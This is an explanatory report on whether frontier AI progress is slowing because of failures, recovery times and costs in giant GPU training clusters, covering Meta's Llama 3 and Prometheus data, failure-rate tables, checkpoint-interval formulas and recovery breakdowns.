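# Is frontier AI progress slowing? The engineering and capital costs of training ever-larger models in giant GPU clusters

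## How a model is trained on a large cluster, and the argument that it has become harder

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. A handful of companies train them on clusters, which are groups of thousands of processors connected by a network fast enough for all of them to work on one job. Most of the processors are graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that do many simple calculations at once. Google and Amazon also design their own AI chips, which do the same work, and "GPU" here includes those chips too.

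Engineers measure the size of a training run by its training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) it uses. Training compute for frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, or roughly ten-thousandfold in all, according to *Trends in AI*, a dashboard from the research group Epoch AI. Companies achieved this growth by running more chips at once, training for longer and buying better chips. Some engineers and forecasters now argue that running more chips at once has become so slow, prone to failure and expensive that it holds back progress in the models.

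### One training step

A language model is a very long list of numbers, called weights, plus the rules for combining them with an input. Training adjusts the weights. In pre-training, usually the longest phase, the model works through text broken into tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts each token from the ones before it. In a later phase, reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks such as programming problems, a grader scores the attempts, and the training software adjusts the weights to make high-scoring attempts more likely. Engineering problems are best documented for pre-training, where a single job can occupy a cluster for months.

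Meta's Llama 3 405B, released in 2024, is a good example because Meta published the details in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). The model has 405 billion weights, which take up 810 gigabytes at two bytes each. The GPU that Meta used, Nvidia's H100, has 80 gigabytes of memory. The weights alone would fill ten GPUs, and training also needs room for gradients and other records, so nobody can train a model like this on one GPU, or even on one server.

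Meta's servers hold eight GPUs each, joined by a very fast short-range link. Meta split every large block of weights into eight pieces, one per GPU, and kept all eight in the same server because this kind of split needs the most communication. It then divided the model's layers into sixteen consecutive stages, each on its own server. One complete copy of the model, called a replica, therefore took 128 GPUs. Meta ran 128 replicas side by side, for a total of 16,384 GPUs.

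In each training step, every replica receives its own 16 passages of 8,192 tokens. That is about 131,000 tokens per replica and nearly 17 million across all of them. The text passes forward through the sixteen stages to produce the model's predictions. The software then works backward through the same stages to compute the gradients, which indicate the direction and strength of the change to each weight that would improve those predictions. The replicas don't need to communicate with each other until this point. GPUs that hold the same piece of the model in different replicas then add up their gradients over the network, and a program called the optimizer uses the sum to update the weights. Every replica then has the same weights and moves on to the next batch of text.

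Meta planned the schedule for Llama 3 405B over 1.2 million training steps. Salpekar, Varma and colleagues at Meta (2026) report in *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* that one step takes around 20 seconds on a later and much larger cluster of about 100,000 GPUs.

In Nvidia's newer NVL72 design, 72 GPUs share the kind of fast link that used to connect only the eight in a server. They usually sit in one rack, though Meta uses a version with two racks of 36. *Inside Prometheus* (Lee, Bayani and colleagues, 2026), an account of Meta's newest cluster, describes the 72 as acting like a single accelerator. The benefit is largely memory. Eight H100s have 0.64 terabytes between them. A 72-GPU system has 14 or more, according to *Vladimir Nesov's Shortform*, a series of posts on the forum LessWrong, and models with trillions of weights need that much memory to run efficiently.

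### Why one faulty GPU can stop all the others

Suppose one GPU fails halfway through a step. It held a piece of the model that no other GPU in its replica has, so the replica can't finish its pass and has no gradients to contribute. The other 127 replicas can't continue, because the sum they are waiting for includes those gradients. To save memory, Meta had also spread the optimizer's records across Llama 3's replicas, so when a GPU failed, a slice of those records was lost too.

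This arrangement, in which every GPU must finish a step before any can start the next, is called synchronous training. Even on a smaller cluster, one failure can stop the whole job. *LLM360 K2* (2025) reports hardware trouble almost every week while training an openly documented model on 480 GPUs. Each time a single GPU failed, the whole job had to restart. The team kept four spare servers so that it could swap one in immediately.

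Meta's engineers found that one slow GPU could hold up thousands of others, and that it was hard to find because it still appeared to be working. Late data transfers over the network can also hold up training. A single step can involve many millions of transfers, and OpenAI's *Supercomputer networking to accelerate large scale AI training* (2026) describes these workloads as a "failure amplifier" because one late transfer can delay the whole job and leave GPUs idle.

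After a failure, a training run can resume from its last checkpoint, a copy of the training state that the software saves at intervals, instead of starting over. The checkpoint contains the weights, the optimizer's records (mostly running averages of past gradients) and a marker of how far the run has got through its data. For Llama 3, each GPU's share was as much as 4 gigabytes, and Meta's storage system briefly ran at its limit when 16,384 GPUs wrote at the same time. Saving checkpoints more often reduces the work lost in a failure but pauses training more.

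After a failure, engineers or software must notice that the job has stalled, identify the faulty machine, replace it, reconnect the GPUs, load the last checkpoint and redo the steps since. All the GPUs must reconnect, even the healthy ones, because the standard communication software needs a fixed list of members when it starts. The recovery time is the time from the failure until the run is making progress again. According to *SCOUT* (2026), a paper on finding faults during pre-training, diagnosis has become the bottleneck in recovery now that engineers can write frequent checkpoints to memory.

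Engineers call any event that sends a run back to a checkpoint an interruption, whether the cause is a hardware failure, a software bug or planned maintenance. A run's goodput is the share of its time spent on useful training, and for Llama 3 it was above 90%.

Training runs make every replica wait for the slowest mainly because this keeps them all in exactly the same state, so the researchers know what they are training and on which data. Other schemes let the healthy replicas carry on without the broken one, but they are harder to build and raise doubts about whether the resulting model is as good.

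### From 16,000 GPUs to hundreds of thousands

Meta trained Llama 3 on up to 16,384 of the 24,000 GPUs in its cluster. Nesov estimates in *Slowdown After 2028* (2025) that the next generation of models, including xAI's Grok 3 and OpenAI's GPT-4.5, trained in 2024 on clusters of about 100,000 H100s. In February 2026, Meta described its Prometheus cluster in Ohio as having tens of thousands of GPUs. By October it had hundreds of thousands, spread over several buildings, and Meta plans to reach about a million.

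Counting GPUs understates the growth, since a chip of Nvidia's Blackwell generation does about 2.5 times the work of an H100. But a cluster's size only sets the maximum size of a training run, and plenty of recent runs are far smaller. Microsoft trained MAI-Base-1, a model with a trillion weights, on 8,192 Blackwell GPUs, according to *MAI-1*, a page of technical notes by Glenn Lockwood. Those are equivalent to perhaps 20,000 H100s, not many more than were used for Llama 3.

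### The argument, step by step

People who think giant clusters have become a drag on AI don't all argue for every part of what follows, but their points fit together into one line of reasoning:

1. A cluster with more GPUs fails more often.
2. Each failure idles the entire cluster, so a bigger cluster wastes a larger share of its time.
3. Errors that nobody notices, and runs that go wrong altogether, waste more again.
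4. Each larger cluster costs more than the last and takes longer to build.
5. Therefore models improve more slowly.

It is almost a matter of arithmetic that more GPUs mean more failures. If a GPU runs for an average of 50,000 hours before it fails, a cluster of 100,000 will have a failure every half hour on average. Failures will become more frequent as clusters grow unless hardware reliability improves just as fast. Repairs also take time to roll out. Vinayak Vashishtha (2026), in *Even the fastest AI clusters can be held back by their release pipelines*, describes updating firmware zone by zone across tens of thousands of machines. One rollout stopped automatically after six days because of a false alarm and took another nine days to finish. Most fixes for failing hardware are delivered through updates like this, and a fix helps only once it is on every machine.

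The waste grows faster than the number of failures, because recovery takes longer on a bigger cluster. At 100,000 GPUs, Salpekar and colleagues expect a failure every 18 minutes and measured recovery times of up to 10 minutes. A 10-minute recovery leaves 8 of every 18 minutes for training, a goodput of 44%. That figure is for ordinary synchronous training, and they give it as their reason for abandoning that method at this scale. Lee, Chen and colleagues (2026) write in *SPARe* that above 100,000 GPUs, restarting can take up most of a run's time.

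Goodput doesn't capture all the waste. A faulty chip can produce a wrong number without raising an error, which engineers call silent data corruption, and because the replicas add up their gradients, one wrong number can spread to all of them. *LLM-PRISM* (2026), a study of such faults, cites Google's estimate that one occurred every week or two while it trained its Gemini models. A run can also fail even when every machine works correctly, if the model stops learning properly because of a problem with the data or the design, and weeks of work on the whole cluster may be lost.

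According to Epoch AI's dashboard, the cost of training a frontier model is rising 3.5-fold a year, and a gigawatt data center, the size now at the frontier, takes about two years to build. A company therefore has to commit money well before it knows what kind of training will work best when the data center is ready. The lead time is the period between that decision and the first usable computing.

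The inference from all this to slower improvement is by far the largest in the argument, and it depends on two assumptions that are not in the list.

A larger cluster can lose more of its time to failures and still do more training. In Meta's bad case, 44% goodput, 100,000 GPUs would do the work of 44,000 that never stop. Llama 3's 16,384 GPUs, at 90%, did the work of about 14,700. Meta would therefore have got about three times as much training from about six times as many GPUs, which is inefficient but still a large increase. Failures slow the growth of compute only if the wasted share keeps rising. Compute at the frontier doubles every 5.2 months on Epoch AI's figures, so a company that always wasted half of its training time would stay about five months behind where it could have been.

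The other assumption is that better models require bigger training runs. If a company can get the same improvement on a cluster it already owns, through more reinforcement learning, better data or a cleverer design, then trouble with the next cluster matters much less.

### Three meanings of "slowing"

Much of the disagreement comes from treating three claims as one: that scaling has become harder, that training compute is growing more slowly, and that models are improving more slowly. Different evidence is relevant to each claim.

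Scaling has become harder if a unit of useful training takes more engineers, spare machines, lost hours or dollars on a larger cluster than it did on a smaller one. The evidence for this comes from failure rates, goodput and construction budgets. Greater difficulty doesn't necessarily mean slower growth, because companies can respond by spending more, and so far they have.

Judging whether training compute is growing more slowly requires knowing how many FLOP the largest runs use each year, which companies seldom publish. In July 2026 the largest run that Epoch AI knew of was still xAI's Grok 4, at about 5×10^26 FLOP, while Nesov guesses that the leading models of 2026 took about twice that. It also matters whether a FLOP count covers pre-training alone or reinforcement learning as well, because a company can hold one steady while it expands the other.

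Compute growth could also slow for reasons unrelated to GPU failures. Training runs have been getting longer by a factor of 1.4 a year, and Epoch AI expects them to reach about nine months around 2027. There are economic reasons not to train for longer than that, so run length would stop contributing to compute growth, after supplying about a third of it. The leading companies have also been taking a rising share of the world's AI chips. Epoch AI points out that once that share is large, their compute can't grow much faster than the chip industry does.

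Compute alone doesn't show whether models are improving more slowly, because that is a claim about what they can do. The usual view is that capability rises with the logarithm of resources, so each tenfold increase brings a similar gain. On that view, if compute growth fell from fivefold a year to a little over twofold, the part of progress that comes from compute would continue at half its former pace. Compute is also only one source of progress. Epoch AI combines many tests into one capability index, and the top score has risen 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models (models trained to work through a problem before answering). Models without that training improved by 6 points a year. Compute had been growing at about the same rate throughout.

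So scaling can become harder even while compute grows as fast as ever and models improve faster than before. Progress could also slow while every data center runs smoothly, if money or useful training text runs out.

### Who stands where

Lockwood, who worked on Microsoft's largest training clusters and is now at the data-storage company VAST, argues that scaling has become harder and is no longer worth the pain. In *AI doesn't need giant supercomputers after all*, a blog write-up of his talk, Lockwood (2026) says that models improve by being "smarter, not bigger". He therefore rejects the last step of the argument, though he provides some of the best testimony for the earlier ones. Epoch AI's *Hardware failures won't limit AI scaling* states its position in the title, though Epoch does expect other limits. The largest models grew tenfold in the year to September 2026, but Nesov, whose concern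 is money and hardware generations, expects the next tenfold increase to take two years and the one after that four. The companies that train frontier models describe the difficulties freely, usually when announcing that they have dealt with them. Lee and colleagues at Meta report more than 85% goodput for pre-training on Prometheus, and OpenAI's engineers say that their new network keeps jobs running through failures that used to crash them. The companies' spending also suggests that the difficulties have not stopped them. Anthropic's spending on compute is growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, talks of faster releases and credits AI systems that help to build their successors, in an interview covered by The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*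 (2026).

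## How often hardware fails as the number of GPUs grows

A single GPU seldom fails. Meta counted 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days of Llama 3's pre-training on up to 16,384 GPUs. Even if a different GPU had caused each one, only about one GPU in 39 would have failed in nearly two months. But a failure in any of them could stop the whole run, so it was interrupted about every three hours.

### The basic rule

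A GPU-hour is one GPU running for one hour. Llama 3's GPUs ran for about 21 million GPU-hours in those 54 days, and dividing that by 419 gives roughly 50,000 GPU-hours per interruption. For a cluster of any size, the average gap between interruptions is then:

> time between interruptions = GPU-hours per interruption ÷ number of GPUs

At Llama 3's rate of interruptions per GPU, a training run on 16,000 GPUs would go about three hours between interruptions, a run on 100,000 would go 30 minutes, and a run on 1 million would go 3 minutes.

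The gaps vary a lot around these averages. If interruptions come at random and at a steady rate, the chance of training for time *t* without an interruption is e^(−t/T), where *T* is the average gap. The chance of an uninterrupted hour is therefore about 73% on 16,000 GPUs, 14% on 100,000, and one in 500 million on 1 million.

For a cluster that is already running, the formula only summarizes recorded failures. It becomes a forecast when the rate from one cluster is applied to a bigger one, which assumes that each GPU adds the same risk in both. The risk could well be higher in the bigger cluster. Salpekar and colleagues write that a cluster of more than 100,000 GPUs inevitably spans several buildings, which requires extra layers of switches and cable. Some problems also appear only at scale. Lablup's *From Detection to Recovery* (2026), an account of training on a cluster of 504 GPUs, describes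 a storage bottleneck that slowed 60 servers but had not appeared in tests on two to four. On the other hand, a bug in the training code may stop a run just as often on 1,000 GPUs as on 100,000, so a bigger cluster could also do better than the formula predicts.

The name "GPU-hours per interruption" is also slightly misleading, because the measure covers everything that can stop a run, including disks, cables and operating systems as well as GPUs.

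### The published rates

Nearly all the public figures for very large clusters come from Meta. The oldest are from an 11-month study of two research clusters with 24,000 of Nvidia's A100 GPUs, the generation before the H100. Salpekar and colleagues give one rate for a recurring job on about 32,000 GPUs and another for 100,000 GPUs. Lee and colleagues give the 2026 rates for Prometheus. Its earlier rates come from ServerNews' *Десятки тысяч ускорителей NVIDIA простаивают в суперкластере Meta✴, ожидая отказа рабочих чипов* (2026), a Russian trade report that relays The Register and Meta.

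Two smaller clusters are useful for comparison. Lablup's uses B200 GPUs, from Nvidia's Blackwell generation. Microsoft Research's *SIGMA* (2025) describes the other, which uses "early-life" AI chips, a new type that the paper doesn't name.

| Cluster or job | Source | Published figure | GPU-hours per interruption | Average gap at 100,000 GPUs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta's A100 research clusters | Meta | 1.8 hours at 16,384 GPUs; a projected 14 minutes at 131,072 | about 30,000 | 18 minutes |
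| Llama 3 | Meta | 419 in 54 days on 16,384 GPUs | about 50,000 | 30 minutes |
| Meta's 32,000-GPU job | Salpekar and colleagues | 2.3 a day per 1,000 servers | about 83,000 | 50 minutes |
| Meta's figure for 100,000 GPUs | Salpekar and colleagues | one every 18 minutes | about 30,000 | 18 minutes |
| Microsoft's early-life chips, 2025 | *SIGMA* | 5.52 a day on over 1,600 chips | about 7,000 | 4 minutes |
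| 504 B200 GPUs, 2025 | Lablup | 17 in 55 days | about 39,000 | 23 minutes |
| Prometheus, early deployment | ServerNews | about 1,000 a day per 8,000 GPUs | under 200 | 7 seconds |
| Prometheus, after a 99% fall | ServerNews | about 11 a day per 8,000 GPUs | about 17,000 | 10 minutes |
| Prometheus, Muse Wonder training | Lee and colleagues | about 47,000 GPU-hours | about 47,000 | 28 minutes |
| Prometheus, October 2026 | Lee and colleagues | over 54,000 GPU-hours | over 54,000 | 32 minutes |
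| Prometheus, target | ServerNews | 2 a day per 8,000 GPUs, or 100,000 GPU-hours | about 100,000 | 1 hour |

The rows don't all count the same things. Meta's 419 for Llama 3 leaves out planned stops, while its count for the 32,000-GPU job includes 42 stops for server maintenance. The 83,000 figure also assumes eight GPUs per server, as in Meta's H100 machines. Lablup's 17 are failures anywhere on the cluster, including some machines that had only slowed down. With so few events, the 95% confidence interval for Lablup's rate runs from about 24,000 to 67,000 GPU-hours. Differences of 10 or 20% between rows therefore mean little, but two of the larger ones need an explanation.

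### A failure every 18 minutes or every 50

Salpekar and colleagues give two inconsistent failure rates. At the rate of their 32,000-GPU job, a 100,000-GPU job would stop about every 50 minutes, but they use 18 minutes, which means nearly three times as many failures. The difference matters because they abandoned ordinary synchronous training over its 44% goodput, which they calculated from the 18-minute figure.

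They call the 18 minutes an estimate in one place and production data in another, and they don't show the calculation. The figure most likely comes from Meta's older research clusters. Scaling the 1.8 hours between failures at 16,384 GPUs to 100,000 GPUs with the basic rule gives 17.7 minutes. Both descriptions would then be fair, since the figure would be an extrapolation from real production records. But those records would come from A100s running a mix of research jobs, not from 100,000 H100s training one model. This origin is inferred only from the arithmetic, and the match could be a coincidence.

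It is also possible that GPUs in the bigger cluster really did fail more often. The 32,000-GPU job ran repeatedly, and Meta had time to find and remove its worst machines. The 100,000-GPU cluster was spread over four buildings. However, the paper's one full-scale experiment can't show how often hardware fails by itself, because it was short and was meant to time the recovery after engineers deliberately shut down a replica.

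The 32,000-GPU rate is much better supported. Meta's list of causes for that job adds up to 678 interruptions, about 74 days' worth at the stated rate. So 50 minutes between failures is probably the better estimate for 100,000 well-maintained GPUs of that generation, and 18 minutes is a sensible figure for planning a cluster that nobody has debugged yet. Prometheus falls in between, at just over half an hour, as does an Epoch AI estimate, which Lablup cites, of a failure roughly every 30 minutes at 100,000 GPUs.

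### Prometheus's first year

Prometheus began with by far the highest interruption rate in the table. ServerNews reports about 1,000 interruptions a day for every 8,000 GPUs in the first phase of deployment, or one every minute and a half, which is enough time for perhaps four training steps. Most of these interruptions may have had causes other than a broken GPU. Over the following year, Meta cut the rate by 99%, to about 11 a day.

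Eleven interruptions a day is about one every 17,000 GPU-hours. Yet Lee and colleagues report one every 47,000 GPU-hours for the training of Muse Wonder, Meta's newest frontier model, which would be only about four a day. Converting between the units doesn't explain the difference, because Meta's target of 2 interruptions a day is almost exactly equivalent to its target of 100,000 GPU-hours per interruption. Spare GPUs don't explain it either, because Meta keeps 8 of every 72 GPUs in reserve, and including or excluding them changes the rate by only about an eighth.

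Perhaps the 11 a day is an average over the whole cluster, while the 47,000 comes from the GPUs that Meta chose for its most important runs. A few bad machines would be enough to explain the difference. If 0.7% of the GPUs still failed at the early rate and the rest ran for 47,000 GPU-hours between interruptions, the cluster average would be 17,000 GPU-hours. The two figures might also come from different months of a year in which the rate was changing fast. There is no direct evidence for either explanation.

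Prometheus became about 90 times more reliable than at the start on the lower figure, and about 250 times on the higher figure. Gains have been much smaller since then. Firmware fixes and other changes after the Muse Wonder runs raised the rate from 47,000 to 54,000 GPU-hours, a 15% gain. Meta must still cut interruptions nearly in half to reach its target.

### What breaks

Salpekar and colleagues attribute 78% of interruptions on the 32,000-GPU job to hardware. The most common cause, at 22.9%, was high-bandwidth memory, the stacks of memory chips beside the processor on each GPU. Devices connected by PCIe, the standard connection between a server's main processor and its other parts, came next at 18.0%. These faults involved both solid-state drives and GPUs.

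Smaller causes made up the rest:

- timeouts in the software that GPUs use to communicate, 9.0%
- faulty computation on a GPU, 7.4%
- software bugs, 7.1%
- maintenance of the servers, 6.2%
- faults in the core of the operating system, 5.8%
- system reboots, 5.6%
- numerical errors, including silent data corruption, 5.5%
- network switches and cables, 5.3%
- solid-state drives, 4.4%

Cooling problems caused 2 of the 678 interruptions. A timeout is more a symptom than a cause, since it shows only that some GPU didn't respond in time.

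The GPU's processor and memory account for a little under a third of the interruptions, or somewhat more if the PCIe faults that involved GPUs are included. More than half of the interruptions would therefore have happened even if the GPUs had never failed.

The ranking of causes also changes from one version of the job to the next. Faulty computation was the top cause until Meta fixed specific faults and began removing malfunctioning GPUs from service sooner. PCIe faults, previously negligible, rose partly because a firmware bug switched drives to read-only mode. A firmware bug can evidently raise an entire cluster's failure rate, and fixing it can lower the rate again without any chips being replaced.

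Other operators report a different mix of failures. Lablup reproduces figures from ByteDance, the company behind TikTok, for clusters with more than 10,000 GPUs. Memory errors made up 38.9% of ByteDance's failures, and software on the servers another 28.0%. Only 1.7% were errors in NVLink, Nvidia's fast short-range link between GPUs. On Lablup's newer B200 cluster, NVLink errors were the largest named cause, with 5 of the 17 failures. Lablup warns that this may partly reflect its monitoring, which relies on error codes from the GPU driver. Those codes cover NVLink errors but not failed network cards.

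Interruption counts also miss many GPUs that slow down without stopping. Wu and colleagues, whom Lablup cites, found such slowdowns in 59% of jobs on 512 to 1,024 GPUs. Lin and colleagues found them in 42.5% of jobs at another company, but the main cause there was software dividing the work unevenly, not bad hardware.

Lablup's engineers looked for a clear warning sign in 751 different measurements from the period before ten GPU failures. No single measurement stood out consistently across the types of failure, so they concluded that a warning system would have to combine several.

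### Why new hardware fails most

Any large delivery of hardware contains some defective parts, and many of them fail as soon as they are under heavy load. On Microsoft's early-life chips, many jobs crashed within 5 to 20 minutes, often while still loading data or a checkpoint. *SIGMA* concludes that some servers had been faulty before the job began. The team then began testing every server before assigning it to a job.

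The false alarm that halted Vashishtha's firmware rollout had a similar cause. The servers that the update seemed to have broken had already been stuck for hours on a known hardware fault, and the reboot exposed it.

New types of chip also fail in ways that nobody has catalogued. On older platforms, most faults produce a standard error code that software can act on. Microsoft's new chips often produced only a vague system error, or hung. Alerts designed for older hardware missed these faults, and experts had to go through the logs by hand. In the initial phase, the median time between failures was as short as 2.67 hours for jobs on more than 1,440 of these chips. Llama 3's training run went about as long between failures on eleven times as many GPUs.

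Microsoft's cluster quickly became more reliable. The longest uninterrupted run by a large job rose from 24 hours in March 2025 to 80 hours in July. This monthly maximum is a noisy measure, and it fell back to 26 hours in May, but other measures also improved. The share of the cluster's chips available for work rose from 86% to about 98%. The average time to detect a faulty server and retest it after repair, excluding the repair itself, fell from 56 hours in March to 5 hours by July.

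Prometheus used a new rack design as well as new chips. Extending NVLink from eight GPUs to 72 takes longer links and many more of them. ServerNews puts the total at more than 600,000. If each link failed only once in a century, one would still fail every hour and a half. Even a slight loss of signal quality can make a link repeatedly drop and re-establish its connection. A single failed GPU could also interrupt the work of its whole rack.

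Meta now monitors the links continuously and stress-tests them before a rack goes into service. It also had to deal with surges in electricity use, because tens of thousands of GPUs starting or stopping at once can overload the power equipment.

Much of the improvement on any cluster comes from finding a few bad machines. In Lablup's records, 3 of the 63 servers account for more than half of the times operators kept a server out of a job. At least two of those three were slow but still running. Operators sometimes exclude a server as a precaution, so not every exclusion reflects a confirmed defect. But Salpekar and colleagues found a similar pattern on a much bigger cluster, where they traced all 37 interruptions from numerical errors to seven of roughly 4,000 servers. Under the basic rule, every GPU is equally risky, but an operator can lower a whole cluster's failure rate by removing a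 few servers.

But a company that keeps expanding always has some new hardware. Prometheus already contains two Nvidia platforms, and Lee and colleagues expect a third, Vera Rubin, soon. If a tenth of the GPUs in a job failed as often as Microsoft's early-life chips and the rest failed at Prometheus's current rate, the average would drop from 54,000 GPU-hours per interruption to about 32,000. Operators therefore have good reason to keep new machines out of their largest runs until they have tested them thoroughly.

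### Whether GPUs are becoming less reliable

The published rates don't show a steady decline in reliability per GPU. Meta's A100 clusters ran for about 30,000 GPU-hours per interruption. Its H100s ran for 50,000 when training Llama 3, and later for 83,000 in the 32,000-GPU job. Its Blackwell GPUs started at under 200 GPU-hours per interruption. By October 2026 they had passed the Llama 3 figure but were still about a third below the 32,000-GPU job. Reliability seems to drop with each big change in design and then recover, which took Meta about a year with Blackwell. This pattern is based on three chip generations at one company, and other companies may have done better or worse.

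Blackwell compares more favorably when we account for how much work each GPU does. One Blackwell GPU does about as much as 2.5 H100s, so 54,000 Blackwell GPU-hours equal about 135,000 H100 GPU-hours. On that basis, Prometheus does roughly 1.6 times as much computing between interruptions as the 32,000-GPU job did.

Interruptions have become so frequent because of the number of GPUs. Meta plans a million for Prometheus, 61 times the 16,384 used for Llama 3. Even if Meta meets its reliability target, GPU-hours per interruption will only have doubled over the same period. A job on all million GPUs would then stop every 6 minutes, or about every 3 minutes at the October 2026 rate. To go three hours between interruptions, as Llama 3 did, Meta would need around 3 million GPU-hours per interruption. That is 30 times the target, and equivalent to one interruption per GPU about every 350 years.

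But few training runs need close to a million GPUs. At Prometheus's current rate, a run the size of Microsoft's MAI-Base-1 (8,192 GPUs) would go more than six hours between interruptions, twice as long as Llama 3 did.

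## How much training time failures cost

For a cluster that fails every three hours, as Llama 3's did, estimates of the training time lost range from 2.1% to 19%. The lower figure comes from Epoch AI's *Hardware failures won't limit AI scaling*, and the higher one from *FFTrainer* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a paper on restarting failed jobs faster. Meta itself reported losing less than 10%. A run loses time when it pauses to save checkpoints, repeats the steps since the last checkpoint, or sits idle while it recovers, but not every estimate counts all three.

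### The checkpoint trade-off

Suppose that saving a checkpoint stops training for a time *c*, and that the software saves one every *t*. Saving then takes up c/t of the run. Suppose also that the cluster has *g* GPUs, each failing at a rate *r*, so the cluster has g·r failures an hour. A failure is equally likely at any point between two checkpoints, so on average it destroys half an interval's work. The share of time lost is then:

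> c/t + g·r·t/2

A longer interval reduces the first loss and increases the second. The total is smallest where its derivative, −c/t² + g·r/2, equals zero, which gives the best interval:

> t = √(2c/(g·r))

The two losses are equal at that interval. Epoch AI worked this out from first principles, then noticed that Young had published the same model in 1974.

Llama 3's training state was 4,860 gigabytes (three numbers for each of 405 billion weights, at four bytes per number). Meta's storage could write 2 terabytes a second, so a save would take about 2.4 seconds. With a failure every 11,000 seconds, the best interval between saves is 231 seconds. Saving then takes about 1.05% of the time and redoing work lost to failures takes another 1.05%, for a total of 2.1%.

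The four-minute interval is a calculated optimum, and Meta may have used a different one. Saving every eight minutes would raise the share of training time lost to only 2.7%. But Zhao and colleagues describe 30 minutes as typical, citing Meta and ByteDance, and at that interval Llama 3 would have lost about 8%. *Every Activation Boosted* (2025) reports that the engineers who trained Ling-1T, a model with a trillion weights, saved every 48 minutes. They used the same formula, which gives 48 minutes if, for example, a run fails once a day and each save takes 48 seconds.

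Slow checkpoint saves substantially reduce the goodput of large jobs. Kokolis, Kuchnik and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Reliability in Large-Scale Machine Learning Research Clusters*, put the time to save a checkpoint at about five minutes on Meta's older A100 clusters. For a job on 12,000 of those GPUs, with restarts that also take five minutes, their formula gives a goodput of about 74% even with the best interval between checkpoints. Cutting the save time to ten seconds raises that to 92%.

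Training can also continue while the software writes a checkpoint in the background, but this can slow training down. When Zhao and colleagues tried it, training steps took about seven times as long, because the copying competed for the link between the GPUs and the server's main memory.

### How large a cluster could get

Epoch AI then estimated the cluster size at which failures would overwhelm training. It set this limit at the point where the average time between failures equals the time needed to save a checkpoint. With 2.5 seconds per save and one failure per 50,000 GPU-hours, the limit is about 70 million GPUs. The simple formula no longer works at that size, because a run may fail several times before it reaches its next checkpoint. A more general version in Epoch AI's appendix gives a goodput of 37% at that size.

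Saving to the memory of other GPUs would be faster than saving to storage. A GPU could send its 4 gigabytes to four others in about a third of a second, which would raise the ceiling to about 560 million GPUs. It would send several copies because the GPUs that hold them can fail too. On Epoch AI's figures for a 60-day run on 1,000 GPUs, an unrecoverable loss would occur once in 533 runs with two copies and once in 2.3 billion runs with three.

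Those odds assume that GPUs fail independently, but the AI company Reflection had several power events that each disabled its entire fleet, according to its *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). A run still needs occasional checkpoints in separate storage to recover from such events, as Epoch AI acknowledges.

Both ceilings also assume that the model stays the size of Llama 3 while the cluster grows. In practice, a company with more GPUs would train a bigger model. If it also increased the training data in proportion, the model's size would grow only with the square root of the number of GPUs, so each GPU would have less of the model to save. The ceiling then rises to at least 94 billion GPUs. Epoch AI concludes that hardware failures will not meaningfully limit future training runs, though it expects scaling up to take a lot of engineering work.

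### The missing term

Every ceiling in that analysis compares the time between failures with the time to save a checkpoint. None of them includes the recovery time, *R*. Each failure costs the run another *R*, so the share of time lost becomes:

> c/t + g·r·t/2 + g·r·R

The best interval stays the same because the new term doesn't contain *t*, but the loss can be much larger. A five-minute recovery after each failure would have taken another 2.7% of Llama 3's training time, more than the other two terms together, for a total loss of 4.8%.

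Epoch AI lists recovery among the three ways that failures waste time. In a note, it estimates recovery time at 5.1 minutes for Llama 3, assuming that all 128 replicas each read the full 4,860 gigabytes from storage. But its formula omits this estimate, even though Epoch AI describes the formula's result, 2.1%, as time spent on "checkpointing and failure recovery".

Both 2.1% and 4.8% are consistent with a goodput above 90%, so Meta's record doesn't show which is closer. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* counts 466 interruptions in 54 days, including planned ones. A 10% loss would average 17 minutes per interruption, including time spent saving checkpoints and repeating steps, so the true average must have been lower. The 19% figure from Zhao and colleagues assumes checkpoints every 30 minutes and recoveries of about 24 minutes, the latter inferred from their formula. Llama 3 evidently lost less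 time per interruption than those assumptions imply.

At Llama 3's size, a few percent either way hardly matters. But the share of time lost to recovery grows in direct proportion to the number of GPUs, while the share lost to saves and repeated work grows only with the square root if checkpoints are saved at the best interval. At Llama 3's failure rate, 100,000 GPUs would have a failure every 30 minutes. Saves and repeated work would then take up about 5% of training time, and a five-minute recovery about 17%. The time between failures would equal the recovery time at 600,000 GPUs, not 70 million.

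### Where the ten minutes go

Salpekar and colleagues had already done a lot of work to speed up recovery when they measured their 10 minutes. They divide it into four parts:

- **Finding replacements** takes up to five minutes if the job returns all its GPUs to Meta's private cloud and requests a new set. Keeping a few GPUs on standby removes most of this delay.
- **Starting connections** between the GPUs takes 17 seconds on 16,000 GPUs and about 200 seconds on 98,000.
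- **Loading** covers starting the training software, checking the machines and fetching the checkpoint. It takes about as long on a large cluster as on a small one.
- **The first step** takes about 200 seconds, against the usual 20, partly because the software has to compile code and queue up training data again.

Connections and the first step therefore account for more than six of the ten minutes. The list leaves out the time taken to notice the failure. The timings are also rough, because Meta couldn't afford to repeat experiments of this size.

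Connection time grew twelvefold while the number of GPUs grew sixfold. *Collective Communication for 100k+ GPUs* (2025), an account of Meta's communication software, traces the problem to the design of Nvidia's standard library. Each GPU has to contact a single coordinator in turn, so at 100,000 GPUs the last one waits 100 seconds to connect. The computation needed to work out the network's layout also grows with the square of the number of GPUs. In total, the standard library takes more than four minutes to set up connections among 96,000 GPUs.

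Meta's rewritten version is up to 11 times faster at setting up the group that contains every GPU. This is hard to reconcile with the 200 seconds in the recovery breakdown, which already reflects Meta's customized software. The 200 seconds may include setting up the job's other groups or come from an earlier version.

Engineers know how to speed up the connection step. *MegaScale* (2024) describes how ByteDance's engineers cut it from 1,047 seconds to under 5 on 2,048 GPUs, and to under 30 seconds on more than 10,000.

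Reading the checkpoint is the only part of recovery that Epoch AI's five-minute estimate includes, but it seems to matter less than the other parts. In one restart that Reflection timed during reinforcement learning, reading the checkpoint took 11.8% of the time between the failure and the next completed training step.

Recovery can also take about ten minutes on a smaller cluster. Reflection's pre-training run for Beam used 6,144 GPUs and recovered 103 times in about three weeks. The median recovery took 9.7 minutes: 5.5 to detect the failure, shut down the job and reschedule it, and 4.2 to start the training software.

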